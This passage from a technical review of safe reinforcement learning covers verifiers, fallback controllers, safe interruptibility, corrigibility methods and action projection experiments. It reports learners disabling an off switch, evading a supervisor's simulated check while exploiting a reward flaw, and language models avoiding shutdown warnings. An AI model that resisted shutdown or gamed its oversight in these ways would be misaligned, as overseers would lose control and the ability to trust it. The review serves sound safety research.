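A verifier can be overcautious even when its model is accurate. Many verifiers for continuous systems permit an action only if a particular fallback controller could keep the system safe afterwards. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s², but its fallback controller brakes at only 2 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the verifier then forbids accelerating at any gap below 47 metres, although 25.4 metres would be enough with full braking. The learner can't explore the states between these two limits, however well it learns to drive.

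Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) criticize monitors and fallbacks that designers fix before training. They write in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* that such a verifier is "blind to the internal state of the learner" and may restrict exploration unnecessarily. The tank's shield avoids this problem because an algorithm can compute every state from which a safe course of action exists. That calculation is usually too difficult with continuous states and actions, so the quality of the fallback matters.

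Their system, Revel, puts the verifier inside the learning loop. It starts with a simple fallback, written by hand and proved safe, and repeats three steps:

1. It trains a neural network to imitate the fallback.
2. It improves the network by reinforcement learning. Whenever the network proposes an action that could lead out of the set of states in which the fallback is proved safe, the fallback acts instead.
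3. It searches for a new fallback that behaves as much like the improved policy as possible and is still provably safe.

The new fallback consists of linear formulas, each for one region of the state space. Revel verifies them by calculating a set that includes every state the system could reach. It never has to verify the network. The best tools of the time could not verify any of the networks from the experiments within half an hour.

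Revel's safety guarantee does not depend on the network, because the monitor and the fallback would make even a random network safe. But the verifier needs access to the learned policy in every round to improve the fallback. Improving the fallback also helps the learner. When the fallback acts, the result does not depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from that step. Accordingly, Anderson and colleagues' bound on the loss in performance grows with the probability that the fallback has to act.

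The experiments compared Revel on ten simulated control tasks with a version whose fallback never changed and with two methods that discourage violations without blocking them. Revel outperformed the fixed fallback on four tasks, two of them by a wide margin. The other two methods both violated the safety rules on eight tasks. In cruise control, one averaged 4 violations per training run and the other 673, and both hit the car in front in the example drives. The car with the fixed fallback slowed down first, while Revel's closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a crash.

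Updating the fallback took 56 seconds in the cruise-control task, compared with about 18 minutes for training the network. On eight of the other nine tasks, updating the fallback took most of the computing time, averaging 87%. On one of them it took seven hours, compared with 16 minutes for the network.

### Learning the model as well

Revel improves the fallback but keeps a fixed worst-case model, which Anderson and colleagues name as a limitation. Wang and Zhu (2024), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, update both the fallback and the model. Their system, VELM, fits mathematical formulas to the data collected so far and allows for errors as large as the largest in those data. It then verifies a simple imitation of the learned policy on this model and uses that imitation to build a new shield. The first policy has no shield because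 there are no data yet. VELM caused far fewer violations than earlier methods with learned models, but it can't guarantee that there will be none, as Revel can when Revel's model is correct.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, from February 2026, the learner practises inside a learned model, where it can try anything without risk. When it controls the real system, a fixed fallback can take over. Some violations occurred early in training, while the model's error estimates were still unreliable, but by the end there were none in any of the ten tasks. In seven tasks, the system earned or tied for the highest average reward among the methods that were always safe.

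One of the ten tasks illustrates Anderson and colleagues' objection to fixed fallbacks. A simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, and its fallback could keep it balanced only near one position. The shield replaced the learner's action at every step, and the robot earned the maximum 1,000 points for staying upright and none for moving forward.

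## What overridden learners learn in grid worlds

The hopping robot never learned to move forward because its shield replaced every action. When overrides are rarer, the learner can still learn its task. Depending on its update rule, it may learn the policy it would have learned without overrides, or it may learn to avoid the situations in which they happen. Researchers have studied this mainly in small grid worlds, where they can work out the right answer by hand.

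### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, June 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Ignoring travel time, these interruptions lower the average reward for going outside from 1 to 0.5, below the 0.6 for sorting. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, even though carrying in the boxes is still the more important job.

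Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the policy that would be best with no further interruptions. Such a learner neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. MIRI's *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) presents this as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building systems that accept correction.

In their proposal, the operator interrupts the robot by temporarily replacing its policy rather than changing what it observes, so going back inside looks like the robot's own decision. This is enough for some learners but not for others, as an example with two rooms shows. In the quiet room, the learner can get a reward of 0.9 and stay, or get a reward of 1 and move to the supervised room. There it can get a reward of 1 again, but an operator sometimes forces it to take an action that gives no reward.

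With a discount factor of 0.5, earning 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the quiet room is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, entering the supervised room is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa then learns to stay in the quiet room, where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to enter the supervised room.

### Separating the proposal from the executed action

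In 2021, Langlois and Everitt extended this analysis to overrides of any kind. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds a function, P_A(a | π, s), to the usual five parts. It gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without overrides, this is the probability that the policy gives to a. For the gearbox's veto and redraw, P_A is zero for illegal actions, and the probabilities of the legal ones are scaled up to sum to 1.

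P_A can depend on the whole policy, not just the action proposed in the current state, so it can also describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network before letting it act.

Suppose the learner is in state s, the override executes action b, and the learner receives reward r and reaches state s′. All the value-based methods that Langlois and Everitt analyse record b, the executed action. The methods differ in how they estimate the value of s′.

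Q-learning moves the entry Q(s, b) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The reward and the next state result from b, no matter who chose it. The maximum covers all actions in s′, including those an override would block. The override therefore changes how often the learner updates each entry, but not the value the entry approaches. The table converges to the correct values for the task without overrides, so choosing the highest entry in each state gives the best policy for that task.

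"Virtual" Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′) in its update target instead of the maximum Q-value in s′, where a′ is drawn from the learner's own policy. The override may execute a different action in s′, but this does not affect the update. As the learner reduces its exploration to zero, a′ becomes the action with the highest Q-value, and the target becomes the same as in Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong had already proposed this change under the name Safe Sarsa.

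"Empirical" Sarsa updates its values using the action actually executed in the next state, s′. If overrides in s′ reduce the learner's return, actions leading there get lower values, so the learner avoids s′. But when choosing an action in its current state, it compares values that assume each action will be executed, so it accounts for future overrides but ignores a possible override of its current choice.

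Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with one state and three actions. Action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 gives a reward of 1 and lets the learner choose again. The override replaces action 3 with action 2 only when the policy always chooses action 3. As long as the policy sometimes chooses action 1, action 3 is worth at least 2.8, so the learner moves towards always choosing it. The override then takes effect, the value of action 3 drops to −0.8, and the learner moves back to action 1.

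Evolution strategies test many slightly different policies, add up the reward each one collects, and move towards the better ones. The override is active during these trials, so the totals include every override's effect on current and future actions. The policy with the highest total is therefore the one that performs best with the override in place.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) attributed such differences to whether a method is on-policy or off-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it is on-policy but converges to the same policy as Q-learning. The differences depend instead on which next action the update uses.

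### Why the proofs exclude a strict veto

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa require the learner to keep executing every action in every state. Random exploration normally ensures this, but Langlois and Everitt point out that it no longer does when an override can replace the randomly chosen actions.

A strict verifier violates the condition. The entry for a forbidden action keeps its starting value, as with the downshift in the gearbox example, so the theorem no longer guarantees that Q-learning finds the policy that would be best without the verifier.

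Orseau and Armstrong avoid the problem by letting some interruptions fail. In one version, the learner explores with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and the operator's command takes effect with probability 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants of at most 1. The probability that a command takes effect approaches 1, but slowly enough for the learner to try every action infinitely often.

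Suppose both constants are 1 and the operator tries to interrupt on every visit. In the first million visits, about 2,000 interruptions fail. The learner chooses randomly on only about 14 of those steps, so the lost protection allows very little exploration. That many failures may be acceptable for a robot in the rain, but not for a gearbox that a single bad shift can break.

### A supervisor that tests the policy in simulation

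Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a task with three states. In the first state, the learner chooses between a real task and a simulation of it, and 10% of the time it gets the one it did not choose. In either one, it can complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort:

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |

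When the learner enters the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task.

Each algorithm trained for 10 million steps in each of 100 runs, and all 100 runs produced the same final policy. The rewards follow from the probabilities of 90% and 10%, without random exploration:

| Learner | Chooses | In the simulation | Proposes in the real task | Average reward per episode |
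|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real task | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real task | Complete | Exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
| Always completing, for comparison | Real task | Complete | Complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

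Q-learning values the real task at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, but choosing it earns −2.6. Training made performance worse, because all entries were tied at first and the tie-breaking rule happened to select the intended policy, which earns 1.8.

Q-learning could learn that exploiting the flaw in the real task gives a reward of 3 only because the supervisor sometimes let it happen. During training, the learner chose actions at random with probability 0.1, so in about 6.7% of the supervisor's checks, the simulated action did not exploit the flaw and the supervisor let the real action through. If the supervisor had blocked every exploit in the real task, the learner would have had no record of that reward.

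Empirical Sarsa learned that the real task usually ends in an abort, so it chose the simulation. It did not learn that its own behaviour in the simulation caused the aborts. The evolution strategy, which searches purely for reward, did learn this, but it needed far more training data than the other methods. It learned to satisfy the check without adopting the check's aim. Langlois and Everitt therefore consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because their behaviour shows the supervisor that the reward has a flaw.

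They distinguish two incentives to avoid overrides. A learner has an adversarial state incentive if it can gain by moving to states where overrides restrict it less, as empirical Sarsa did by choosing the simulation. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it can gain by changing its policy to avoid triggering the override, as the evolution strategy did. Direct reward search creates both incentives, empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

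*Discovering Agents* (2022) questions the causal diagrams that Langlois and Everitt used to identify these incentives. The same diagram can describe two systems with different incentives, so a diagram alone may not show that a system is safe. Their diagram could also suggest that the learner sees the override before choosing its action. A corrected version shows that the learner sees only the state, although its policy may have adapted to how overrides work. The criticism does not affect the convergence proofs, which do not rely on the diagrams.

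### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues designed two grid worlds in which the learner should respond to overrides in opposite ways. In both, the learner loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

In the off-switch task, the way to the goal leads through a corridor where the learner has a 50% chance of being stopped for the rest of the episode, which lasts up to 100 steps. It can prevent this by making a detour to a button that disables the off switch. If the direct route takes 10 steps, it earns 40 points without an interruption and −100 with one, an average of −30. A detour that adds 4 steps always earns 36. The learner therefore earns more on average by disabling the off switch, but the designers want it to leave the switch alone.

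In the whisky task, the learner can pick up a bottle worth 5 points on its way to the gold. After that, most of its actions are random, so it takes much longer to reach the goal. This time, the learner should take the changed actions into account and avoid the whisky.

Langlois and Everitt ran their four algorithms on both tasks. For the whisky task, they used a smaller grid and biased the random actions away from the gold. A learner that drinks the whisky and then keeps proposing a move to the right goes right on only 19% of steps and left on 36%.

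| Learner | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No (as intended) | Yes (a mistake) |
| Virtual Sarsa | No (as intended) | Yes (a mistake) |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes (a mistake) | No (as intended) |
| Evolution strategy | Yes (a mistake) | No (as intended) |

Every algorithm gets one task right and the other wrong, because it either accounts for the changed actions in both tasks or ignores them in both. Q-learning drinks the whisky because it updates its values as if it could still walk straight to the gold afterwards.

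The final behaviour was the same in every run, though Langlois and Everitt report 10 runs in one place and 15 in another. Virtual Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies during training on the off-switch task. Their theorem does not cover that task, because a stopped learner can never execute its own actions, so some actions remain untried.

The original experiments with neural networks gave similar results. Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network, ignored the off switch, and A2C, an on-policy actor–critic method, learned to disable it. Rainbow also drank the whisky, but avoided it when Leike and colleagues replaced its Q-learning update with Sarsa's.

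The Q-learner also quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its update summed the rewards from three real steps instead of one. Those rewards depend on the executed actions, so a multi-step update can make a Q-learner respond to overrides.

### Choosing what to record

Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to record the executed action instead of the proposed one before it ignored the off switch. When an interruption replaces "left" with "up", recording "up" means that the bad outcome lowers the value of "up", while "left" keeps the value it earned in uninterrupted episodes. If the code records "left", the value of "left" falls, and the detour to the button becomes worthwhile.

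This is the basis of Langlois and Everitt's remedy. By choosing what to record, the designer decides whether the learner treats an override as part of the environment:

- If the record lists the executed action, Q-learning ignores the override. This is right for the off switch.
- If the record lists the proposed action, the override becomes part of the environment, and Q-learning takes it into account. This is right for the whisky, because the learner then finds out that proposing "right" often takes it left.

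The same choice between recording executed actions and recording proposals arises with a safety verifier. If a supervisor is present only during training, the learner should not come to rely on the supervisor's corrections, which favors recording executed actions. If the verifier stays in place permanently, the learner should usually take it into account, which favors recording proposals. The proof by Oh and colleagues takes the second approach.

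The remedy works only if the override depends solely on the state and what the policy does in that state. In the simulation test, the supervisor's decision in the real task depends on what the policy does in the simulation. Recording the proposed action would not make the override a fixed rule of the environment, because the supervisor could allow an action proposed by one policy and abort when another policy proposes the same action.

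Orseau and Armstrong left open whether designers can easily make policy-gradient methods safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the override favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. If a policy always proposes the best action, the override therefore usually replaces it with one of the other two.

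Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa learned to do exactly that and scored −0.46 on average. The evolution strategy learned to propose the worst action most of the time and scored 0.55. REINFORCE split its proposals almost evenly between the two better actions and scored −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt give no general explanation for REINFORCE's behavior, so their theory doesn't predict what a policy-gradient learner will do under overrides.

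In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) studied a similar choice for verifiers that use projection. A designer can treat the projection as part of the environment or build it into the policy as a final step. Markgraf and colleagues proved that both options have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, but the updates differ.

Suppose the highest safe command is 1. Projection changes proposals of 1.5 and 3 to 1, so both earn the same reward, which gives the learner no reason to prefer the smaller correction. If the projection is part of the policy, the update contains no information about the difference between the two proposals. If it is part of the environment, the learner depends on its critic's estimates of the values of unsafe proposals. In the experiments, the problem was worse when the projection was part of the policy.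 With suitable penalties for unsafe proposals, however, putting the projection in the policy worked as well as or better than putting it in the environment.

### Several learners at once

A learner can also respond to interruptions of another learner. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui et al., 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, but not when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a collision. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car gets more reward by following too closely, despite a small penalty. Adam then no longer dares to brake, even on a snowy road.

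Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm does not solve this, because Adam's braking is part of the environment for Bob's car. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that interruptions do not distort the updates if every learner observes all the executed actions and uses a suitable rule, such as Q-learning. If each learner observes only its own actions, interruptions can distort the updates even in a game with a single state.

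Their solution is to signal each interruption to the learners, which then discard the records from those steps. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that discarding interrupted records can itself bias learning, but El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in their setting the remaining records have the same transition probabilities as they would without interruptions. Signaling the interruptions increases the coupling, however, because an override of one car must also be reported to the other car's learner.

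### Making shutdown cost nothing

Q-learning ignores overrides even when doing so lowers its reward, as happened in the simulation test. Other researchers have changed the reward to try to remove the learner's incentive to avoid shutdown. But *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that maximising a single reward function can't guarantee every property required for corrigibility in a broad class of problems where the learner can switch itself off or tamper with its reward.

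*Enter the Matrix* (2017) proposes moving an interrupted learner into a simulation, where it continues to collect reward. The learner then loses no reward from the interruption, as long as it can't tell the simulation from the real environment.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead compensates the learner in advance. The learner predicts the total reward it would earn if it rejected a shutdown signal. It receives this amount either way, plus a bonus of 8 for accepting. If it predicts 40, it receives 48 for accepting and 40 for rejecting. In the grid-world tests, only this version behaved as intended. A prediction error larger than the bonus could make rejecting look better.

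*Parenting* (2019) replaces the reward with a person's preferences between short clips of behaviour. In 100 trials after 50 questions, the learner's preferred policy never pressed a button that disabled interruptions, though the true rate of pressing it could still be as high as about 3%. The method depends on the person recognising when the learner is trying to avoid an interruption.

Another approach makes the learner indifferent to how long an episode lasts. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which learners chose shorter and longer episodes with roughly equal probability and collected nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

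Thorstad objects that a learner can lose a lot of reward through this indifference. If a short episode yields 1 coin and a long one yields 10, an indifferent learner averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary learner always chooses the long episode and collects 10. The loss grows without limit as the long episode becomes more valuable. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness, which compares only episodes of the same length, differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

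Thorstad also questions how far the theoretical arguments apply to other systems. A learner can take a shutdown request as evidence that continuing would be harmful, so it may have a reason to comply if it values human preferences. In a test by Schlatter and colleagues, 13 language models worked on maths problems and received a warning that they would soon be shut down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

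Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that unclear instructions caused at least part of it. Such fixed tests can also end up in a model's training data. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) therefore inserts shutdown requests at different points in recordings of other tasks, so researchers can keep creating new tests.

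## Replacing, projecting and masking actions on a simulated quadrotor

When a verifier blocks a robot's move in a grid world, it has only a few others to choose from. A drone's rotor thrust can take any value in a range, so a verifier that blocks a command has infinitely many allowed ones to replace it with. Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, and holding a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) at a fixed point. All three methods used the same set of safe states, so the comparison tests how the verifier changes actions rather than how strict its safety limits are.

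### Three formulas for a legal action

Let a be the proposed action, b the executed action and φ(s, a) the verifier's verdict, which is 1 for a legal action and 0 for an illegal one. Replacement follows this rule:

b = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise b = ψ(s)

The function ψ (psi) uses only the state, not the proposed action, to pick a legal action. It can choose uniformly at random from the legal actions or use a fixed fallback controller.

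Projection looks for the nearest legal action:

b = the action x with the smallest distance to a for which φ(s, x) = 1

Projection replaces an illegal action with the nearest legal one and leaves legal actions unchanged. To find the replacement, the verifier has to solve an optimisation problem before the next command is due. Two common ways to set up this problem are control barrier functions and model predictive control. A control barrier function turns a limit on the state, such as a minimum height, into a limit on the current command. Model predictive control searches for a sequence of commands that ends in a safe region, and executes the first. Small rounding errors sometimes left the problem without a solution, so Krasowski and colleagues recommend keeping an earlier plan or a fallback controller in reserve.

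A mask for a finite list of actions sets the probability of each illegal action to zero and rescales the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) × π(a | s) / (total probability of the legal actions in s)

If three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is illegal, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. This doesn't work directly for a continuous range, so Krasowski and colleagues instead shrink the full range of commands to fit the legal one:

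b = (a − a_min) × (b_max − b_min) / (a_max − a_min) + b_min

If commands run from −4 to 4 and the legal ones from −1 to 1, this mask turns a proposal of 4 into 1 and a proposal of 1.5 into 0.375. It also changes proposals that were already legal, so 0.5 becomes 0.125.

### Where the learner explores

The three formulas lead to different exploration, even with the same policy and the same legal set. Suppose the learner draws its proposals from a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. About 52% of the proposals are then illegal, nearly all of them because they are too high. The table shows which commands the system executes:

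| Method | Below 0 | Above 0 | Exactly one value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 40% | 60% | – |
| Replacement by a fallback of 0 | 14% | 34% | 52% at 0 |
| Projection | 14% | 34% | 50% at 1, 2% at −1 |
| Mask that shrinks the range | 16% | 84% | – |
| Mask that cuts off the illegal part | 28% | 72% | – |

Random replacement spreads the illegal half of the proposals evenly over the legal range, so the learner explores more but uses less of what it has already learned. With projection, the learner repeatedly tries actions on the boundary and tries those in the interior much less. The shrinking mask narrows the bell curve but keeps its shape.

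Krasowski and colleagues found that projecting actions onto the boundary of the legal set often left few legal actions at the next step, and that a few illegal proposals in a row could shrink the set to almost nothing. They suggest projecting to a point inside the boundary instead, by a margin that the learner could adjust.

### Four learning records

The designer has to decide what the learner stores after an override. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four possible records. In the table, r is the reward for the executed action and p is a penalty for proposing an illegal one. The next state in every record is the one the system actually reached.

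| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed action a | r |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed action a | r − p |
| Safe action | Executed action b | r |
| Both | One record with a, one with b | r − p for a, r for b |

The penalty applies only when the proposal was illegal, and "both" adds a second record only in that case.

The safe-action record suits off-policy learners better than on-policy ones, whose update treats b as the policy's own choice. When the policy is a bell curve, one record pushes its mean in proportion to

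(stored action − mean) / (standard deviation)²

Suppose the mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A typical proposal lies one standard deviation from the mean and gives a push of 5. If projection executes 1 and the learner stores that action, the push is 12.5 in the other direction. If random replacement executes −0.6, the push is 52.5, over ten times the typical push, for an action the policy would practically never have chosen.

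The naive record avoids this distortion because the policy did produce the action a. Adding a penalty discourages the learner from proposing illegal actions.

### Results on the pendulum and the quadrotor

The simulated quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane. Its state has six numbers, two each for position and velocity and one each for tilt and the rate at which the tilt changes. The learner sets the thrust and a tilt command of up to 15 degrees either way, while random disturbances push on the quadrotor. The reward is higher the closer the quadrotor is to its target, with a small deduction for large commands.

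For the verifier, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states in which the right commands can always keep the quadrotor, despite any disturbance within the assumed limits. This set plays the same role as the water tank's winning region. The verifier permits a command only if that command is certain to lead to another state in the set.

They trained five learners: DQN (a deep Q-network), TD3, PPO with continuous actions, PPO with a finite list of actions, and SAC (an off-policy actor–critic method that also rewards varied behaviour). Each version ran with ten random seeds, for 200,000 steps on the quadrotor and 60,000 on the pendulum.

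No learner with a verifier broke a safety rule in either task. During training, random replacement with the naive record scored higher on average than projection or masking and changed far fewer actions than projection did. The next table gives the average quadrotor scores of four of the learners over 30 test episodes after training. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better, and the percentages are intervention rates.

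| Method and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, finite list | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 | −0.88 |
| Random replacement, naive | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) | −0.15 (5%) |
| Random replacement, safe action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) | −0.15 (5%) |
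| Random replacement, both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) | −0.16 (5%) |
| Projection, naive | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.20 (52%) |
| Projection, penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Projection, safe action | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.19 (49%) |
| Projection, both | −0.39 (57%) | −0.35 (16%) | −0.21 (28%) | −0.20 (49%) |

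Without a verifier, three of these four learners had violation rates of 94% to 96% in the test. The fourth, PPO with a finite list of actions, had no violations and scored as well as the best shielded version. So a verifier is not always necessary for a good final policy, although the unshielded learners broke the rules during training.

Adding a penalty gave the best average results for both replacement and projection. Over the four learners in the table, it raised the mean score from −0.215 to −0.188 with random replacement and from −0.275 to −0.245 with projection. However, continuous PPO did slightly worse with a penalty under projection, as did TD3 under replacement. PPO's scores also varied a lot, with standard deviations of up to 0.16, so small differences in them mean little.

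Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves, averaged over all five learners, that storing the executed action helps projection and harms replacement. The final test scores differ more clearly between on-policy and off-policy learners. With the safe-action record, both versions of PPO did badly under either method, and the verifier changed 68% to 86% of their actions. TD3 and SAC did at least as well with that record as with the naive one. The pendulum results show a similar pattern. Nearly all versions scored between −0.06 and −0.15, but PPO with projection and the safe-action record scored −1.14 with continuous actions and −0.52 with a finite list.

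On the quadrotor, masking produced TD3's best score, −0.16, but continuous PPO scored only −0.43 with it. Masking's intervention rates can't be compared with those of the other methods, because Krasowski and colleagues measured them by the size of the legal set instead of the share of changed actions.

They recommend using a penalty wherever possible, and the safe-action record only for off-policy learners. A fixed fallback with a penalty was simple to build and among the best methods, scoring −0.31, −0.19, −0.20 and −0.17 for the four learners in the table. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a control barrier function or a predictive controller. In both tasks, however, the learner's goal is to stay near the middle of the safe set, where safety and reward rarely conflict.

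### Different proposals with the same effect

Projection turns many illegal proposals into the same executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. If the legal set is [−1, 1], proposals of 1.5 and 4 both become 1. If the reward is 2, the naive record lists 2 for both proposals, so the learner cannot find out that 1.5 was nearly legal and 4 was far outside the set.

With two commands, the effect depends on where the proposal lies. If each command must be between −1 and 1, the proposals (1.5, 0.3) and (4, 0.3) both become (1, 0.3). The learner can still get information about whether to change the second command, which passes through unchanged. Beyond a corner of the allowed range, it can't get this information for either command. For example, every proposal with both commands above 1 becomes (1, 1).

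Random exploration helps only near the boundary. A learner that draws proposals with a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 makes a legal proposal about 25% of the time, so it can compare the results of different actions. If the mean is 4, practically every proposal becomes 1, and the learner has no different results to compare.

Replacement merges even more proposals than projection, because ψ ignores the proposal, but it did better in the quadrotor benchmark. A likely reason is that a random substitute is usually worse than the best legal action, so replacement in effect penalizes unsafe proposals. If the reward is simply the executed command, a proposal of 1 earns 1. A proposal of 4 also earns 1 under projection but averages 0 under random replacement.

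For projection, designers have to add one. A common choice charges for the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action, multiplied by a weight w:

penalty = w × (a − b)²

With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025 for the proposal of 1.5 and 0.1 × 3² = 0.9 for the proposal of 4. Their rewards fall from 2 to 1.975 and 1.1, while a direct proposal of 1 keeps the full 2. The reward now rises as an illegal proposal moves towards the legal set, however far away it starts. A constant penalty, which was enough to improve the results of Krasowski and colleagues, separates legal proposals from illegal ones but penalises 1.5 and 4 equally.

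A penalty in the reward also lowers the value of actions that lead to later corrections. With a discount factor of 0.9, a legal action loses 0.81 in value if it leads to a correction with a penalty of 0.9 at the next step, so the learner can avoid situations in which it tends to propose illegal actions.

### The filter in the environment or in the policy

If the projection is treated as part of the environment, the learner's critic estimates the value of proposed actions, and the learner must learn the projection's effects from experience. If it is treated as part of the policy, it becomes the last layer of the policy's neural network. The critic then estimates only the value of executed actions, and the learner uses the projection's formula when it updates the policy.

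Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same best achievable value. They start from the fact that, for a given policy network, the same proposals lead to the same executed actions whether the projection is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. Any legal policy is also possible in the environment version, because the learner can propose the legal actions directly. The proof assumes that the legal set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Otherwise the nearest legal action may not be unique. If only commands of at most −1 or at least 1 were legal, a proposal of 0 would be equally close to −1 and 1.

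For some learners, even the individual updates are identical. A2C draws its actions at random and uses a critic that values states, not actions. It judges a step by the difference

r + γv(s′) − v(s)

where v(s) is the critic's estimate for state s. The action does not appear in this expression, and in both versions the update adjusts the probability of the proposal. Two A2C learners that start with the same parameters and see the same data therefore stay the same throughout training.

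The versions differ for a learner such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and whose critic estimates each action's value separately. TD3 improves its policy by moving the output in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

With the filter in the environment, a perfect critic would give the same value to every proposal above 1, including 1.5 and 4. Its estimate would be flat there, giving the learner no direction in which to adjust its proposals. A real critic is a neural network with errors, so its estimates usually have some slope. Markgraf and colleagues argue that these errors can help the learner leave the flat region.

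With the filter in the policy, the update multiplies the critic's slope by the filter's slope, which is the change in the executed action per small change in the proposal. Suppose the critic's slope at 1 is −2, so a lower command would be better. The filter outputs 1 for proposals of both 1.5 and 1.49, so its slope there is 0. The update is 0 × (−2) = 0, and would be 0 however accurate the critic was, so the policy stays at 1.5.

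### Projection with and without penalties

Penalties have to take a different form when the filter is in the policy, because changing the reward doesn't change the filter's slope. Markgraf and colleagues tested two remedies:

- A distance loss adds the squared distance between a and b directly to the policy update. It considers only the current step and has no effect once the proposal reaches the boundary.
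- A penalty critic is a second network that predicts the total of all future penalties for a proposal. It can draw the policy into the interior of the legal set, and it makes the learner pursue the same goal as a penalty in the reward does in the environment version.

They tested these methods on a pendulum, a quadrotor with two separate thrust commands, a robot that steers around three obstacles, and a building with a battery and a heat pump. They trained each version seven times. The table shows mean test returns for TD3. For methods with a penalty weight, it shows the best result from weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2.

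| Task | Environment, no penalty | Environment, penalty | Policy, no remedy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy version did much worse on three tasks, and several of its training runs never converged. The environment version did not have these problems. In the statistical tests, the policy version with a remedy matched or beat the penalised environment version on every task, but the differences on the quadrotor are small compared with the variation between runs. Choosing the best of four weights after testing also favours the methods that have a weight.

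The advice to always add a penalty does not hold for all of these tasks. On the quadrotor, a penalty weight of 2 in the environment version cut corrections from 194 to 46 per episode and improved the return. On the pendulum, the unpenalised TD3 learner almost never needed a correction, and every penalty weight tested made it worse. In the building, penalties reduced corrections from 17 per episode to between 0 and 3 but lowered the return.

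A2C, whose updates don't depend on where the filter is placed, needed the penalty far more on the pendulum. Without a penalty, the verifier corrected its actions about 170 times per episode and the return was −177. With a penalty weighted 0.5 in the reward, corrections fell to 0.5 per episode and the return rose to −25. The distance loss gave a still higher return of about −8.

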